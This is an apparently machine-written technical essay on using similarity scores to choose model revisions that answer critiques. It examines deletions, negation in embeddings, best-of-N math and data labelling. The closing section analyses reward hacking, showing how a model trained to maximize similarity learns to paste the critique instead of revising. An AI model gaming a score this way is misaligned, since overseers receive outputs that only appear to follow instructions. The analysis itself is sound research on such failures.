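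On the 60 test comments, BM25 reached a micro-F1 of 9.8 out of 100, and a similar method that takes the cosine between weighted word counts reached 9.6. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from June 2026, reached 36.0. The program took the six highest-scoring changes for each comment, so it didn't matter if scores were generally higher for some comments than for others. Picking six at random would give an F1 of about 0.7. BM25 again did far better than chance and far worse than a good language model, which suggests that the single cut-off in *ARIES* was not the main reason it did poorly there.

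The BM25 query also included the authors' description of the change they had made, which a training filter would not have. Sundar and colleagues say recall was low because comments and replies often describe the purpose of a change without repeating its wording.

Their one test of embeddings reached 6.9. It trained a small classifier on averaged internal states of the language model Gemma 3 instead of using the cosine from a model built to produce embeddings, so it leaves open how well a modern embedding model would do. The correct answers were also uncertain, because two annotators chose exactly the same set of changes for only 37% of comments. A change counted as correct only if both had marked it, so some of the "errors" were probably changes that one annotator had marked.

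Researchers who study code review have mostly used language models to answer this question. In *RAG-Reflect*, Shanto, Asaduzzaman and Ngom (2026) predict whether a comment on the programming site Stack Overflow triggered a particular edit. A pair counts as valid only if the edit addresses the comment and makes no unrelated changes. Their system shows a language model similar past cases, then has it review its first answer, and reaches an F1 of 78. This score is not comparable with those above, because the system judges one pair at a time instead of searching a long list. They argue that shared words are not enough to link comments to edits, because comments are short and the right edit may only add a missing argument to a line of code. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025) also uses language models to decide whether programmers addressed a review comment, after testing the models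 on a hand-labelled sample.

Two studies compared critiques with other critiques and showed how much the wording of the same request can vary. In an example from *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026), a person and an AI tool raised the same concern about an indexing error, but their comments had a ROUGE-L of 7 out of 100 and an embedding similarity of 55. If a revision fixed that error, its similarity to the critique would depend heavily on whether the person or the tool had written the critique. This supports the idea that a more varied group of critics made similarity less reliable in 2023.

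The other study, *SEFORA* (2026), gives the best reason to think that newer embeddings would do better. It collected teachers' feedback on student essays, and human annotators scored how similar pairs of comments were. BLEU and chrF correlated with the human scores at less than 0.1, and BERTScore and two older embedding models at less than 0.3. A newer OpenAI model, text-embedding-3-large, reached 0.67, but only after the researchers began each comment with a phrase labelling it as an instructor's feedback. They still considered this too low for reliable evaluation. Comparing two comments is also easier than comparing a comment with a revision, because two comments are the same kind of text.

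Researchers already use similarity to measure whether writers follow feedback. In *Double-Edged Sword or Sharp Tool?*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied 28,977 pairs of drafts and revisions by Chinese school students, who had received suggestions from a language model and their teachers. They calculated the cosine similarity between each suggestion and every sentence the student had changed or added, then took a weighted average that depends mostly on the closest sentences. For example, if two changed sentences had cosines of 0.6 and 0.3, the first would get 95% of the weight and the average would be 0.59. They counted a suggestion as adopted if its average exceeded 0.5.

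By this rule, students adopted 85% of the language model's suggestions and 92% of those that teachers had written or substantially revised. The rule does not count old content, but the paper's main text reports no check of it against human judgment. A student who rewrites a sentence about her grandmother could pass the cut-off for any suggestion about the grandmother, whether or not she followed it. The teachers' suggestions may have had a higher rate because they better suited students' needs, as Wang and colleagues believe, or only because their wording was closer to that of the essays.

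## Kinds of critique that similarity misreads

The experiments on Reddit summaries and scientific papers mixed many kinds of critique, so their average results hide which kinds similarity scores misjudge. A similarity score rises mainly when a revision gains words or ideas that the critique contains. This works when a critique names a missing fact, but many critiques ask for changes that lower the score or have no predictable effect on it.

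| Kind of critique | Example | A good response | How the score errs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add named content | Mention that his sister apologised | Gains the critique's key words | Often right, but too high if other content is lost |
| Delete | Remove the claim that he was fired | Loses words that the critique contains | Too low: the unchanged text scores higher |
| Correct | Say that he resigned, not that he was fired | Replaces one phrase from the critique with another | Too low if the critique repeats the error |
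| Change the form | Make it shorter | Keeps the content and changes length or style | Has little to do with the request |
| Indirect remark | Only one dataset was used | Adds content that the critique does not name | Too low: a text that repeats the complaint scores higher |
| Vague remark | This leaves out the most important part | Adds content that the critique does not name | Close to random |
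| Several points | Mention the apology and remove the firing | Gains some of the critique's words and loses others | Too high for revisions that make only the additions |
| Mistaken critique | Mention that his sister apologised (she did not) | Leaves the text alone | Too high for revisions that add the false claim |

Pure deletion requests are fairly rare, at least for scientific papers. D'Arcy and colleagues sorted 182 of their review comments by the action requested. The largest group, 42%, asked for an explanation of some detail, and only 8% asked the authors to remove something. Changes of form are more common. *Re3* (2024) describes a dataset of document revisions whose test set has 8,937 edits, 35% of which concern grammar or clarity.

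### Deletions, corrections and mixed requests

A deletion request is the clearest failure because the critique quotes the text that should disappear. Here are four summaries compared with the seven-word critique "Remove the claim that he was fired", using ROUGE-1 F1:

| Summary | Shared words | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Unrevised: He was fired, quarrelled with his sister and moved home. | he, was, fired | 6/17 = 0.35 |
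| Claim deleted: He quarrelled with his sister and moved home. | he | 2/15 = 0.13 |
| Claim corrected: He resigned, quarrelled with his sister and moved home. | he | 2/16 = 0.13 |
| Claim kept, quarrel lost: He was fired and moved home. | he, was, fired | 6/13 = 0.46 |

Both revisions that follow the critique score far below the unrevised text. The highest score goes to a summary that keeps the false claim and deletes something true. Generating more candidates makes this worse because the program has more chances to find a revision that doesn't follow the critique.

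Giving rare words more weight does not help either. Suppose that fifteen of twenty revisions follow the critique by deleting the claim and five keep it. If BM25 uses the twenty revisions as its collection, "fired" counts for far more than "he" because only five revisions contain it. All five revisions that keep the claim then rank above the fifteen that delete it.

For corrections, whether the score rises depends on how the critic words the request. With the critique "Say that he resigned", the F1 rises from 0.14 for the unrevised summary to 0.31 for the corrected one. With "Say that he resigned, not that he was fired", it falls from 0.32 to 0.22. The second critique names the error more explicitly, which would help a human reviser but gives the uncorrected summary the higher score.

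Critiques with several points combine these effects. Take "Mention that his sister apologised and remove the claim that he was fired":

| Summary | F1 |
|---|---|
| Only the addition: He was fired, quarrelled with his sister, who apologised, and moved home. | 0.56 |
| Unrevised: He was fired, quarrelled with his sister and moved home. | 0.52 |
| Both changes: He quarrelled with his sister, who apologised, and moved home. | 0.43 |
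| Only the deletion: He quarrelled with his sister and moved home. | 0.38 |

The summary that does everything the critic asked ranks below the one that does nothing.

### Requests that don't name the wanted text

A word-matching score can't show whether a revision followed a request about form, such as "Make it shorter". None of the summaries above contains any of those words, so they all score zero. A program could check this request by counting words, but only if it first identified it as a request about length.

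When a critique is indirect, similarity scores can favor a revision that admits the fault over one that fixes it. Suppose a reviewer writes "Only one dataset was used". One author adds "We repeated the experiment on ImageNet" (a standard collection of images), which addresses the critique but shares no words with it. Another adds "Only one dataset was used, which limits our conclusions". That sentence only admits the fault, but it has an F1 of 0.71 with the critique.

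This pattern occurs in real revisions. D'Arcy and colleagues compared GPT-4's edits for 85 review comments with those made by the papers' authors. GPT-4 reused the wording of the comment in 48% of cases and the authors in 4%, so similarity to the comment would probably be higher for GPT-4's edits whatever their quality. GPT-4 also put off part of the request to later work or another part of the paper in 21% of cases, against 6% for the authors. For example, when a reviewer said it would be interesting to know how a method works for node classification, GPT-4 wrote that performance on node classification was beyond the paper's scope and an "interesting direction for future work". This edit contains most of the reviewer's key terms but none of the requested results.

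When a critique is mistaken, the reviser should usually leave the text alone. The effect on the similarity score depends on whether the critic asked for an addition or a deletion. If the critic wants the summary to say that the sister apologised, and she never did, revisions that add the false claim score higher. If the critic wants to delete the claim that the man was fired, and he really was, the summary that keeps the claim scores higher. The second result is right, but only because similarity scores are generally wrong about deletions. Authors often resist their critics, whereas 94% of GPT-4's edits in the same comparison fully complied with the comment.

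### Negation and exclusion in embeddings

Embeddings help when a revision uses different words from the critique, but they help less when the critique asks to delete a claim, because the request is still about that claim. The same problem arises in search when a user asks for all of an actor's films except one. Tests of search use queries instead of critiques, but the calculation is the same, with the two texts embedded separately and the candidates ranked by similarity.

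*NevIR* (Weller, Lawrie and Van Durme, 2023) is a test built from 2,556 pairs of passages that differ in a negation. In one pair, steel replaced nickel in coins everywhere "except in the United States and Canada" according to one passage, and throughout the Americas according to the other. For each pair, crowd workers wrote two questions, one that only the first passage answers and one that only the second does. A model passes if it ranks the right passage first for both questions, so random ranking would pass 25% of the time. Three people each ranked ten sampled pairs without a mistake.

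No embedding model passed more than 11.1% of the time. The models fell below chance because they gave the two passages nearly identical embeddings and tended to rank the same passage first for both questions.

Van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with newer models in *Reproducing NevIR*. These models did better, but most still scored below chance.

| Model | How it compares the texts | Pairs passed |
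|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | | 25.0% |
| Best embedding model in the 2023 test | Separate embeddings | 11.1% |
| gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct | Separate embeddings | 19.0% |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | Separate embeddings | 22.6% |
| GritLM-7B | Separate embeddings | 39.0% |
| o3-mini | Language model reads the question and both passages | 77.3% |

The OpenAI model in this table did best at comparing teachers' comments in *SEFORA*, so a model can be good at detecting what two texts have in common and still be insensitive to a negation.

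Queries that exclude something are closer to deletion critiques. *ExcluIR* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2024) includes 3,452 queries that ask for one document and rule out a related one. BM25 ranked the right document above the excluded one 53.5% of the time, where chance is 50%. Neural models that compare embeddings did so 54% to 68% of the time, depending on the model and its training data.

*E-SENS* (Kim, Myung and Han, 2026) ran the same queries over 90,406 documents and found that newer embedding models matched the subject of a query well but often failed to apply the word "except". Every model placed the right document in the top five for about 94% of queries. But the document that should have been excluded was also in the top five for 73% to 74% of queries with two Qwen3 models and 88% to 89% with two OpenAI models.

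*Omni-Embed-Audio* (2026) compares searches for sound recordings that use queries such as "male speech without a female voice" with searches that use shortened versions such as "male speech". Adding the exclusion made the ranking worse for all four models, because naming the unwanted sound made the query more similar to that sound.

A small correction inside a long text may hardly affect its embedding. Abrishamchian, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Under Contradiction*, had a language model reverse one claim in each of about 63,000 documents. In one, a claim that a child's white blood cell count "will return to normal" after an infection became "often remains elevated". The researchers then compared how similar the two versions were to the same search query. For two recent embedding models, Qwen3-Embedding-8B and a small Jina model, the median difference in similarity was 0.01. The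 models scored the original higher in 56.0% and 52.2% of pairs, respectively, close to the 50% expected by chance.

BM25 was more consistent, scoring the original higher in 84% of pairs when the edit changed less than 2% of the document. This does not show that BM25 scores can identify the right claim, since the queries covered whole topics and the benchmark counted both versions as useful. The embedding models' small score differences matter more here, because if reversing a claim moves the score by 0.01, almost any other difference between two revisions could outweigh it.

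Many corrections also don't involve the word "not". *A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Negation for NLP and Neural Retrievers* (2025) sorts the *NevIR* pairs by type of negation and finds that models do better when a negation applies to a whole sentence than when it is a prefix, as in "unlocked", or only implied. Changing "was fired" to "resigned" is one of the harder cases.

### Training against these errors

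Further training can make embeddings more sensitive to negation. One popular model rated "Global warming is real" as more similar to "Global warming is a hoax" (cosine 0.81) than to "There is no doubt that global warming is real" (0.78). After training on negated and hedged sentences, the scores were 0.39 and 0.85, according to *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*. The model's pass rate on *NevIR* rose from 8.1% to 40.6%, but its score on general search tests fell from 43.1 to 35.8.

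Such training may not teach negation in general. When van den Elsen and colleagues trained an embedding model on *NevIR*, it improved on that test but not on *ExcluIR*, and training on *ExcluIR* did not help with *NevIR*. Only a model that processed the query and document together improved on one test after training on the other. A developer who trained an embedding model on deletion critiques therefore could not assume that it would handle corrections.

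Many recent embedding models also accept an instruction with the query, such as "Retrieve the corresponding translation". In principle, a developer could write "Find the revision that carries out this critique". Myntti, Kanerva and colleagues (2026), in *Your Prompt Should Do More*, tested whether such instructions work. They took collections of questions and answers and added a paraphrase of each question to the pool of possible answers. A model that followed an instruction to find the answer should have ignored the paraphrases.

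Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B ranked the right answer first for 72.4% of questions without the paraphrases and 1.4% with them. Adding unrelated questions instead lowered the figure only to 68.5%, so the larger pool was not the main cause of the drop. The instructions also had less influence than one would expect. For one of the best models on a set of science questions, a string of random letters was among the most effective instructions.

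Two of the eight models still succeeded about 95% of the time on translation with their best instruction and language. For the Qwen model, training with paraphrases as wrong answers raised its success rate from 1.4% to 47.0% and barely changed its ordinary search results, though it still chose something else more than half the time. If critiques work like questions here, a revision that restates the critique would usually score higher than one that carries it out, unless a developer trained the model to tell them apart.

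### Length, position and literal matches

Word-overlap scores can favour revisions that have lost content, and embeddings have a similar bias. In *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) isolated several such biases using questions about people, places and works, such as "Where was James Paul Maher born?" For each test, they built 250 pairs of documents that differed in one respect and checked whether one kind of document scored consistently higher than the other.

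The models gave higher scores to a sentence containing the answer than to the same sentence followed by the rest of its article. They also scored a document higher when the answer came at the beginning than later, when a name had the same form as in the question ("US" and "US" rather than "US" and "United States"), and when the name was repeated. Fayyaz and colleagues think the extra text lowers the score because the model compresses everything into one embedding, so unrelated sentences dilute the relevant one.

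To see how the biases combine, they paired two extreme documents. One repeated the name from the question twice and added a sentence about it that did not contain the answer. The other contained the answer, with four unrelated sentences before it and four after. The models scored the document with the answer higher in only 0.4% to 8.0% of pairs, and the best result came from ReasonIR-8B, which is much larger than most of the others. Ordinary documents are rarely this extreme, so the figures describe a worst case.

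These biases would predictably distort a choice among revisions. If two revisions both mentioned the apology, the shorter one would tend to score higher even if it left out the quarrel. A change near the end of a long text would count for less than the same change near the beginning. A revision that copied the critic's phrase would score higher than one that expressed the same idea naturally. The bias towards short texts would happen to help with "Make it shorter" and hurt with "Add more detail". It may also have contributed to similarity's poor result on Reddit summaries in 2023, where keeping the longest revision worked best. But the effects could be weaker in those summaries, which were only a sentence or two long, than in whole articles.

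### Comparing the critique with the change alone

Much of the trouble with deletions comes from comparing the critique with text that the revision kept. The main fix is to compare the critique only with the words that changed. For "Remove the claim that he was fired", the successful revision removes the words "was fired". Both words appear in the critique, which gives an F1 of 4/9, or 0.44. The unrevised summary removes nothing and scores zero. The summary that drops the quarrel and keeps the claim also scores zero, though it had the highest score before.

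The program must also compare the critique with the right set of words, either those added or those removed. If it used the removed words for the critique "Mention that his sister apologised", a revision that deleted "quarrelled with his sister" would also score 0.44, even though the critic wanted to hear more about her. A critique with several points needs splitting first, so that the program can compare each request with the right part of the change.

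The same issue arises when a program subtracts one embedding from another. Word counts can serve as a very simple embedding. Subtracting the draft's counts from the successful revision's gives −1 for both "was" and "fired". The critique has +1 for each, so multiplying the two sets of numbers word by word and adding the results gives −2, while the unrevised text gives 0. A program that picks the highest value therefore keeps the false claim. It has to pick the lowest value to remove the claim, but the highest when a critique asks for an addition.

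Finding what changed is error-prone. *Making Revisions Understandable* (2026), a survey of research on edits, warns that comparing versions word by word lumps together different kinds of edit and fails to recognise paraphrases and moved text. Suppose a critique asks for "he was fired" to be deleted, but the reviser moves it to the end of the summary. A simple comparison may list the phrase as removed, and a program that looked only at removed words would then count the deletion as done. Matching passages by meaning avoids some of these mistakes, but it again relies on embeddings.

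Some evidence suggests that differences carry information that ordinary similarity misses. In the image-and-text models that *Similarity Is Not Logic* examines, the shift caused by adding "not" to a concept ranked images correctly about 70% of the time, where chance is 50%. *NSFL* (2026) re-ranks search results using differences between similarity scores instead of the scores themselves. This raised one embedding model's pass rate on *NevIR* from 25.6% to 50.8% without further training. Neither experiment involved critiques, and both methods still made many errors.

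Another repair subtracts the unwanted content from the score. Kim, Myung and Han had a language model extract the excluded part of each query, then ranked documents by

> score = similarity to the query − β × similarity to the excluded part

With OpenAI's larger embedding model, setting β to 0.3 reduced the share of queries with the excluded document in the top five from 89% to 54%, while the right document stayed in the top five for 94%. With β at 1, excluded documents almost disappeared from the top results, but the right document was missing far more often.

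Deletion critiques would need a stronger penalty than most search queries, because they contain little besides the unwanted content. In the example about the firing, with F1 as the similarity and "he was fired" as the excluded part, β must exceed 0.79 for the successful revision to outscore the unrevised text. An embedding-based penalty this strong could also lower the score of "he resigned", whose embedding is probably close to that of "he was fired". Kim, Myung and Han found such failures when the right and excluded documents had similar embeddings.

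The best evidence from real critiques comes from a subset of *ARIES*, the edits that add a whole new paragraph. These edits have no old text that could distort the score. D'Arcy and colleagues calculated the F1 for them separately.

| Method | All edits | New paragraphs only |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 1.6 | 5.5 |
| SPECTER2 embeddings, no extra training | 10.3 | 14.0 |
| BM25 | 11.3 | 13.3 |
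| SPECTER2 embeddings, trained on comments and edits | 21.5 | 19.6 |
| GPT-4, given many edits at once | 27.0 | 36.2 |
| Human expert | 70.7 | 70.6 |

On new paragraphs, BM25 and the untrained embeddings scored only 2 to 4 points higher, about the same gain as random guessing, and the trained embeddings scored slightly lower. Similarity should have improved much more if old text were the main reason for the low scores. The samples are small, and the 95% interval for BM25 on new paragraphs is 4.7 to 30.0, but these results suggest that isolating the change solves only part of the problem. Reviewers mostly describe what is wrong with a paper, and authors respond with details that the reviewers could not have written.

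## What a similarity filter does to a training set

A filter that often misjudges individual revisions can still improve a training set if it is right more often than chance over thousands of critiques. We can calculate how much it improves the set from the within-item correlation between the filter's scores and the revisions' quality.

### The gain from keeping the best of N

Suppose that a model writes N revisions for one critique and a program keeps the one with the highest score. Assume that score and quality are jointly normal, meaning that each follows a bell curve and they are linearly related, with correlation r. If Z is a revision's score in standard deviations above the average and σ is the standard deviation of quality, then

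> expected quality of a revision with score Z = average quality + r × σ × Z

The program keeps the revision with the largest Z. On average, that value is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution, which is 1.16 for N = 5 and 1.87 for N = 20. Therefore

> expected gain over a random choice = r × σ × expected maximum of N standard normals

*Predict the Reward, Not the World* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves this for AI agents that choose which of several programs to run. It notes that the result is the breeder's equation from genetics, which predicts how much a trait improves when breeders select the best parents.

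The table gives the gain in standard deviations of quality.

| Correlation r | Best of 5 | Best of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 1.16 | 1.87 |

A gain of 0.35 moves the average training example from the middle of the model's revisions to about the 64th percentile. The expected maximum grows slowly with the number of candidates, so making up for a poor score takes many more of them. In an example from Lee and colleagues, a judge that orders 61.5% of pairs correctly (r = 0.35) has to choose from 907 candidates to match a judge that orders 79.4% correctly (r = 0.80) and chooses from eight.

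The gain also shrinks when the candidates are all about equally good. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, studied several responses to each of 5,000 chatbot prompts and found that only 19% of the variance in quality was between responses to the same prompt. The standard deviation within a prompt was therefore 44% of the overall standard deviation, so a gain of 0.35 within-prompt standard deviations is only about 0.15 overall standard deviations.

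Landesberg's data also allow a rough check of the formula, which predicts that a score with correlation r will capture a fraction r of the possible gain from a perfect choice. Five language-model judges each chose among four responses to each of about 500 prompts. GPT-5.2 had a within-prompt correlation of 0.70 and captured 69% of the possible gain, while Llama 3.3 70B had a correlation of 0.23 and captured 19%. For all five judges, the correlation and the fraction of the gain captured were within 0.06 of each other.

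The formula overestimated the gain for GPT-5 on the full 5,000 prompts, where a correlation of 0.27 captured 21% of the possible gain. Landesberg attributes the shortfall partly to ties, since GPT-5 tied two thirds of the pairs and the program had to choose between them at random. Embedding similarities almost never tie, so a similarity filter would avoid this loss. A pilot in which one model wrote all four responses, as happens with revisions, is more worrying. There, a correlation of 0.29 captured only 2% of the possible gain, though with 24 prompts this could easily be chance.

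### What the published win rates imply

The same model can turn the win rates that Scheurer and colleagues reported in 2023 into rough correlations. If the random choice could be any of the five revisions, it was the selected revision itself one time in five, which counts as a tie and earns half a win. So

> win rate = 0.1 + 0.8 × (chance that the selected revision beats one of the other four)

Even a perfect method would win only 90% of the time. For a weak correlation r, the win rate is about 0.5 + 0.33 × r.

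| Way of choosing | Win rate | Implied r | Range within two standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the critique | 48.3% | −0.05 | −0.23 to 0.13 |
| Yes/no questions | 56.0% | 0.18 | 0 to 0.36 |
| Longest revision | 65.0% | 0.45 | 0.29 to 0.60 |

If similarity's correlation were 0.13, the top of its range, keeping the highest-scoring of five revisions would gain 0.15 standard deviations. Keeping the longest of five gains about 0.52. To match that, the similarity filter would need roughly 20,000 revisions per critique.

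These correlations depend on several assumptions. If the researchers always drew the random revision from the other four, the implied correlations would be about a fifth smaller. Ties between different revisions have the opposite effect. Scheurer and colleagues allowed ties because some revisions were copies of the draft or very similar in quality, and frequent ties bring every win rate closer to 50%. If 30% of the comparisons were ties, a method with a 65% win rate would have won 71% of the rest. Noise in the human rankings has a similar effect, so the correlations with true quality may be stronger than the table suggests. Even so, a win rate below 50% would not be evidence that similarity improved quality, and the rankings measured only quality.

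### When the top scores go to bad revisions

The normal model assumes that quality keeps rising with the score, all the way to the top. That is doubtful for similarity to a critique, because a text that merely repeats the critique would get the highest score of all. *Whether or Where?* (2026) gives a formula that works for any relationship between score and quality:

> expected quality of the selected candidate = ∫ Q(u) × N × u^(N−1) du, for u from 0 to 1

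Here u is the fraction of candidates that a given candidate outscores, and Q(u) is the average quality of candidates at that position in the ranking. Half of the weight falls on the top 13% of scores with five candidates, and on the top 3.4% with twenty. The quality of the few highest-scoring revisions can therefore matter more than the correlation between score and quality across all revisions.

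Here is an invented case in which revisions with higher scores usually follow the critique more often, but the top 5% mostly parrot it.

| Position by score | Followed the critique | Chance that the selected revision comes from here, N = 5 | Same, N = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest 50% | 40% | 3% | 0% |
| Next 45% | 70% | 74% | 36% |
| Top 5% | 20% | 23% | 64% |

A random revision followed the critique 52.5% of the time. Keeping the highest-scoring of five revisions raises this to 58%, but keeping the highest-scoring of twenty lowers it to 38%, even though the score correlates positively with following the critique throughout. A developer who tested the filter with five candidates and then generated twenty, expecting a larger improvement, would make the training set worse.

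### Keeping everything above a cut-off

Some filters keep every revision whose score exceeds a cut-off. Suppose that 60% of all revisions followed their critiques, and that the filter passes 60% of those and 50% of the rest. Out of 1,000 revisions, it keeps 360 that followed the critique and 200 that did not. The share that followed their critiques rises from 60% to 64%, but the filter discards 440 revisions, including 240 that followed their critiques.

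The calculation is simpler with odds:

> odds after filtering = odds before × (pass rate of revisions that followed / pass rate of the rest)

In this example, the odds that a revision followed its critique rise from 1.5 to 1.5 × 60/50 = 1.8. A training set in which 90% of revisions followed their critiques has odds of 9, so the filter would have to pass good revisions six times as often as bad ones to produce it. The yes/no questions of 2023 raised the odds that a revision addressed the critic's main point by a factor of only 1.4.

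A stricter cut-off usually helps if good revisions are more common among the highest scores, but it discards more data. It makes the training set worse if the highest-scoring revisions merely repeat the critique.

### Which changes survive

A similarity filter may raise the share of successful revisions in a training set while also changing the mix of revision types, which that share doesn't measure. Similarity scores tend to fall when a revision makes a requested deletion. Suppose that every revision in a pool followed its critique, and that 70% made additions and 30% made deletions. If the filter keeps 80% of the additions and 20% of the deletions, 1,000 revisions shrink to 560 additions and 60 deletions. Deletions fall from 30% of the data to about 10%, although every remaining example is correct. In the peer reviews that D'Arcy and colleagues studied, 8% of comments asked for a removal.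 If deletions started at that share, the same filter would reduce them to about 2%.

A program that keeps only the highest-scoring of N revisions for each critique leaves deletion critiques as common as before, but the revisions it keeps for them often fail to make the deletion. Suppose that 75% of revisions make a requested deletion and that any revision that leaves the text in place outscores all those that remove it. The program then keeps a successful revision only if all N succeed, which happens 24% of the time with five candidates and 0.3% of the time with twenty.

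These failures can cancel out real gains elsewhere, as in this example with five candidates:

| Critique asks for | Share of critiques | Followed, random choice | Followed, highest similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| An addition | 70% | 60% | 80% |
| A deletion | 30% | 75% | 24% |
| Either | 100% | 65% | 63% |

If you look only at the average, the filter appears to do almost nothing. Something similar may help explain the 48.3% win rate on Reddit summaries, but deletions alone probably don't account for it, because most of those critiques were about missing content.

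A filter's random mistakes mainly weaken the improvement, whereas a consistent preference for certain revisions gives the model a pattern to learn. This distinction matters because the model's training examples leave out the critiques. A cut-off that removes most deletions leaves few examples in which a summary omits an unsupported claim. Best-of-N selection is worse in this respect, since it trains the model on summaries that still contain the claims critics wanted removed.

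### A case where word overlap labelled data well

Word overlap can produce accurate training data when it compares the right texts. D'Arcy and colleagues needed thousands of review comments matched to the edits that answered them to train the models they tested on *ARIES*. Labelling all 24,000 of their reviews by hand would have taken roughly 12,000 hours, since an expert needs about 30 minutes per review.

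D'Arcy and colleagues used the authors' replies to the reviewers instead. Authors often quote a comment and write their answer beneath it. A program looked for lines in the replies that nearly matched at least 40 characters of a review, and took the text that followed as the answer to that comment. It then compared the answer with every edit in the paper and accepted the edits with at least 25% overlap in bigrams, or pairs of adjacent words. This gave 3,892 comments with matched edits from 1,678 papers. The researchers checked 50 of the matches by hand and found 46 correct, a precision of 92%.

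A reply suits this method because the same person writes the reply and the edit, usually at about the same time, and both state what is new. For example, the author who answered "Only one dataset was used" by adding "We repeated the experiment on ImageNet" might have told the reviewer, "We repeated the experiment on ImageNet and found the same pattern". That reply contains all five bigrams of the new sentence, while the comment contains none. The quotation then links the reply to the comment, so the program doesn't need to infer how a complaint about datasets relates to a sentence about ImageNet.

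However, the same procedure had low recall, finding only 2% of the true matches in the hand-labelled papers. Apparently, most edits that answer a comment share too few words with the reply, or the author never quoted the comment. Because an edit without a match could still be a correct answer, D'Arcy and colleagues took their training examples of wrong answers from other papers. The low recall was tolerable because raw data were plentiful.

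More seriously, a model trained on the surviving matches learned from unusually long edits. The matched edits added 158 tokens on average, compared with 89 in the hand-labelled data. D'Arcy and colleagues partly expected this because matches had to meet a minimum length. The longer edits also shared more words with the comments (8.3% against 6.6%), but most of that difference disappears when comments and edits of similar length are compared. The matched edits were otherwise fairly typical, and the proportion that added a whole new paragraph was almost the same (65% against 64%).

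This method's success gives little reason to trust similarity between critiques and revisions. In the hand-labelled papers, 1.7% of all pairs of a comment and an edit were true matches. Raising that share to 92% multiplies the odds of a true match by more than 600, compared with 1.2 in the cut-off example above. A developer could ask a model to describe its changes, then compare that description with the revision. High overlap would suggest that the model made the changes it described, but a person or program would still have to check whether the critic wanted those changes.

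### The missing training experiment

No published experiment appears to isolate the effect of a similarity filter on a trained model. Such an experiment would train one model on revisions chosen by similarity to the critique and another on revisions chosen at random from the same candidates, with everything else equal.

In the 2022 study by Scheurer and colleagues, a model trained on revisions selected by similarity wrote summaries that won 57% of direct comparisons with those of a model trained on unrevised summaries. The standard error was 5 points, and the study did not compare either model with one trained on randomly chosen revisions. In 2023, the researchers trained only on revisions chosen by asking a language model yes/no questions. Later pipelines also tend to use language models to choose revisions. *Refine-n-Judge* (2025), for example, has a model revise an answer repeatedly, uses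 a language-model judge to decide which revisions to keep, and fine-tunes on the results.

The closest comparison comes from *Selective Reflection-Tuning* (2024), which trains models on instructions and responses that another model has rewritten. One version selected rewritten pairs by the cosine similarity between instruction and response, and another selected them at random. The text describes the similarity version as slightly better than the random one, but the results table shows a lower score for similarity (1.128) than for random selection (1.174). The difference is small either way, and the paper calls the similarity method ineffective. An instruction also differs from a critique because it asks for a whole response, so there is no draft whose unchanged words could distort the score.

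Measuring the filter's own effect would take a large evaluation. In 2023, with 5,000 training examples, the model trained on selected revisions beat human-written summaries 31.3% of the time, compared with 27.3% for the model trained on unrevised summaries. Critiques, revision and selection together added 4 points. The test used 698 posts, and if the errors in the two figures are independent, their difference has a standard error of 2.4 points. The filter's own contribution is probably smaller than 4 points. Detecting an effect of 2 points at two standard errors would take roughly 4,000 test posts, and separate results for additions and deletions would take more.

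## What happens when a model is trained to score high

A filter can only select from the revisions a model writes. If none of twenty revisions copies the critique, the filter can't select a copy, however well a copy would score. Training changes what the model writes, so a trick that raises the score and first appears in one revision out of a hundred can become the model's normal behaviour.

Repeating the filter is enough to cause this. Suppose that a model receives a draft and a critique, and that a share p of its revisions use a trick that outscores every honest revision. A developer keeps the highest-scoring of N revisions for each critique and trains the same model on them. The trick's share of the training examples is then

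> new share = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If p starts at 1% and the model learns to use the trick as often as its examples do, then with N = 20 the trick appears in 18% of revisions after one round and 98% after two. Under the same assumptions, with N = 5 the share reaches nearly 100% after four rounds. In the Reddit experiments, the training examples left out the critiques, so the trained model could not have learned to copy them, though it might have picked up phrases typical of critiques.

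Reinforcement learning optimizes for the score more directly. The model writes several outputs for the same input, a program scores them, and training makes the outputs with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely. Preference training does something similar with pairs of outputs in which one scored higher than the other.

Preference training can raise a score much more than filtering does. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to reconstruct a short text from the internal state of another language model that had just processed it. For each text, the model produced eight reconstructions, which were scored on how well they preserved the gist, a detail, and the names and numbers. Filtering, which meant fine-tuning on only the best reconstructions, raised the average gist score from 0.254 to 0.257 on a scale from 0 to 1. Preference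 training on pairs of good and bad reconstructions raised it to 0.334. A single round of filtering may therefore change a model only slightly, which limits both the damage from a bad score and the benefit from a good one.

### Copying the critique

The easiest way to resemble a critique is to repeat it. Here are the scores of five texts compared with "Mention that his sister apologised":

| Text | ROUGE-1 recall | ROUGE-1 F1 | BLEU |
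|---|---|---|---|
| Unrevised: He was fired, quarrelled with his sister and moved home. | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0 |
| Apology added, nothing lost: He was fired, quarrelled with his sister, who apologised, and moved home. | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0 |
| Apology added, quarrel lost: He was fired and moved home after his sister apologised. | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Critique pasted on: He was fired, quarrelled with his sister and moved home. Mention that his sister apologised. | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
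| Critique alone: Mention that his sister apologised. | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Pasting the critique onto the unchanged text beats both honest revisions on every score. Its F1 is 10/20, which is twice the five matching words divided by the twenty words in the critique and the pasted version combined. BLEU is an even worse training signal because it gives both honest revisions zero, so a model trained on it would get no reward until it started copying. Pasting also wins when the critique asks for a deletion. With "Remove the claim that he was fired", the pasted version has an F1 of 0.58, while the revision that removes the claim has 0.13.

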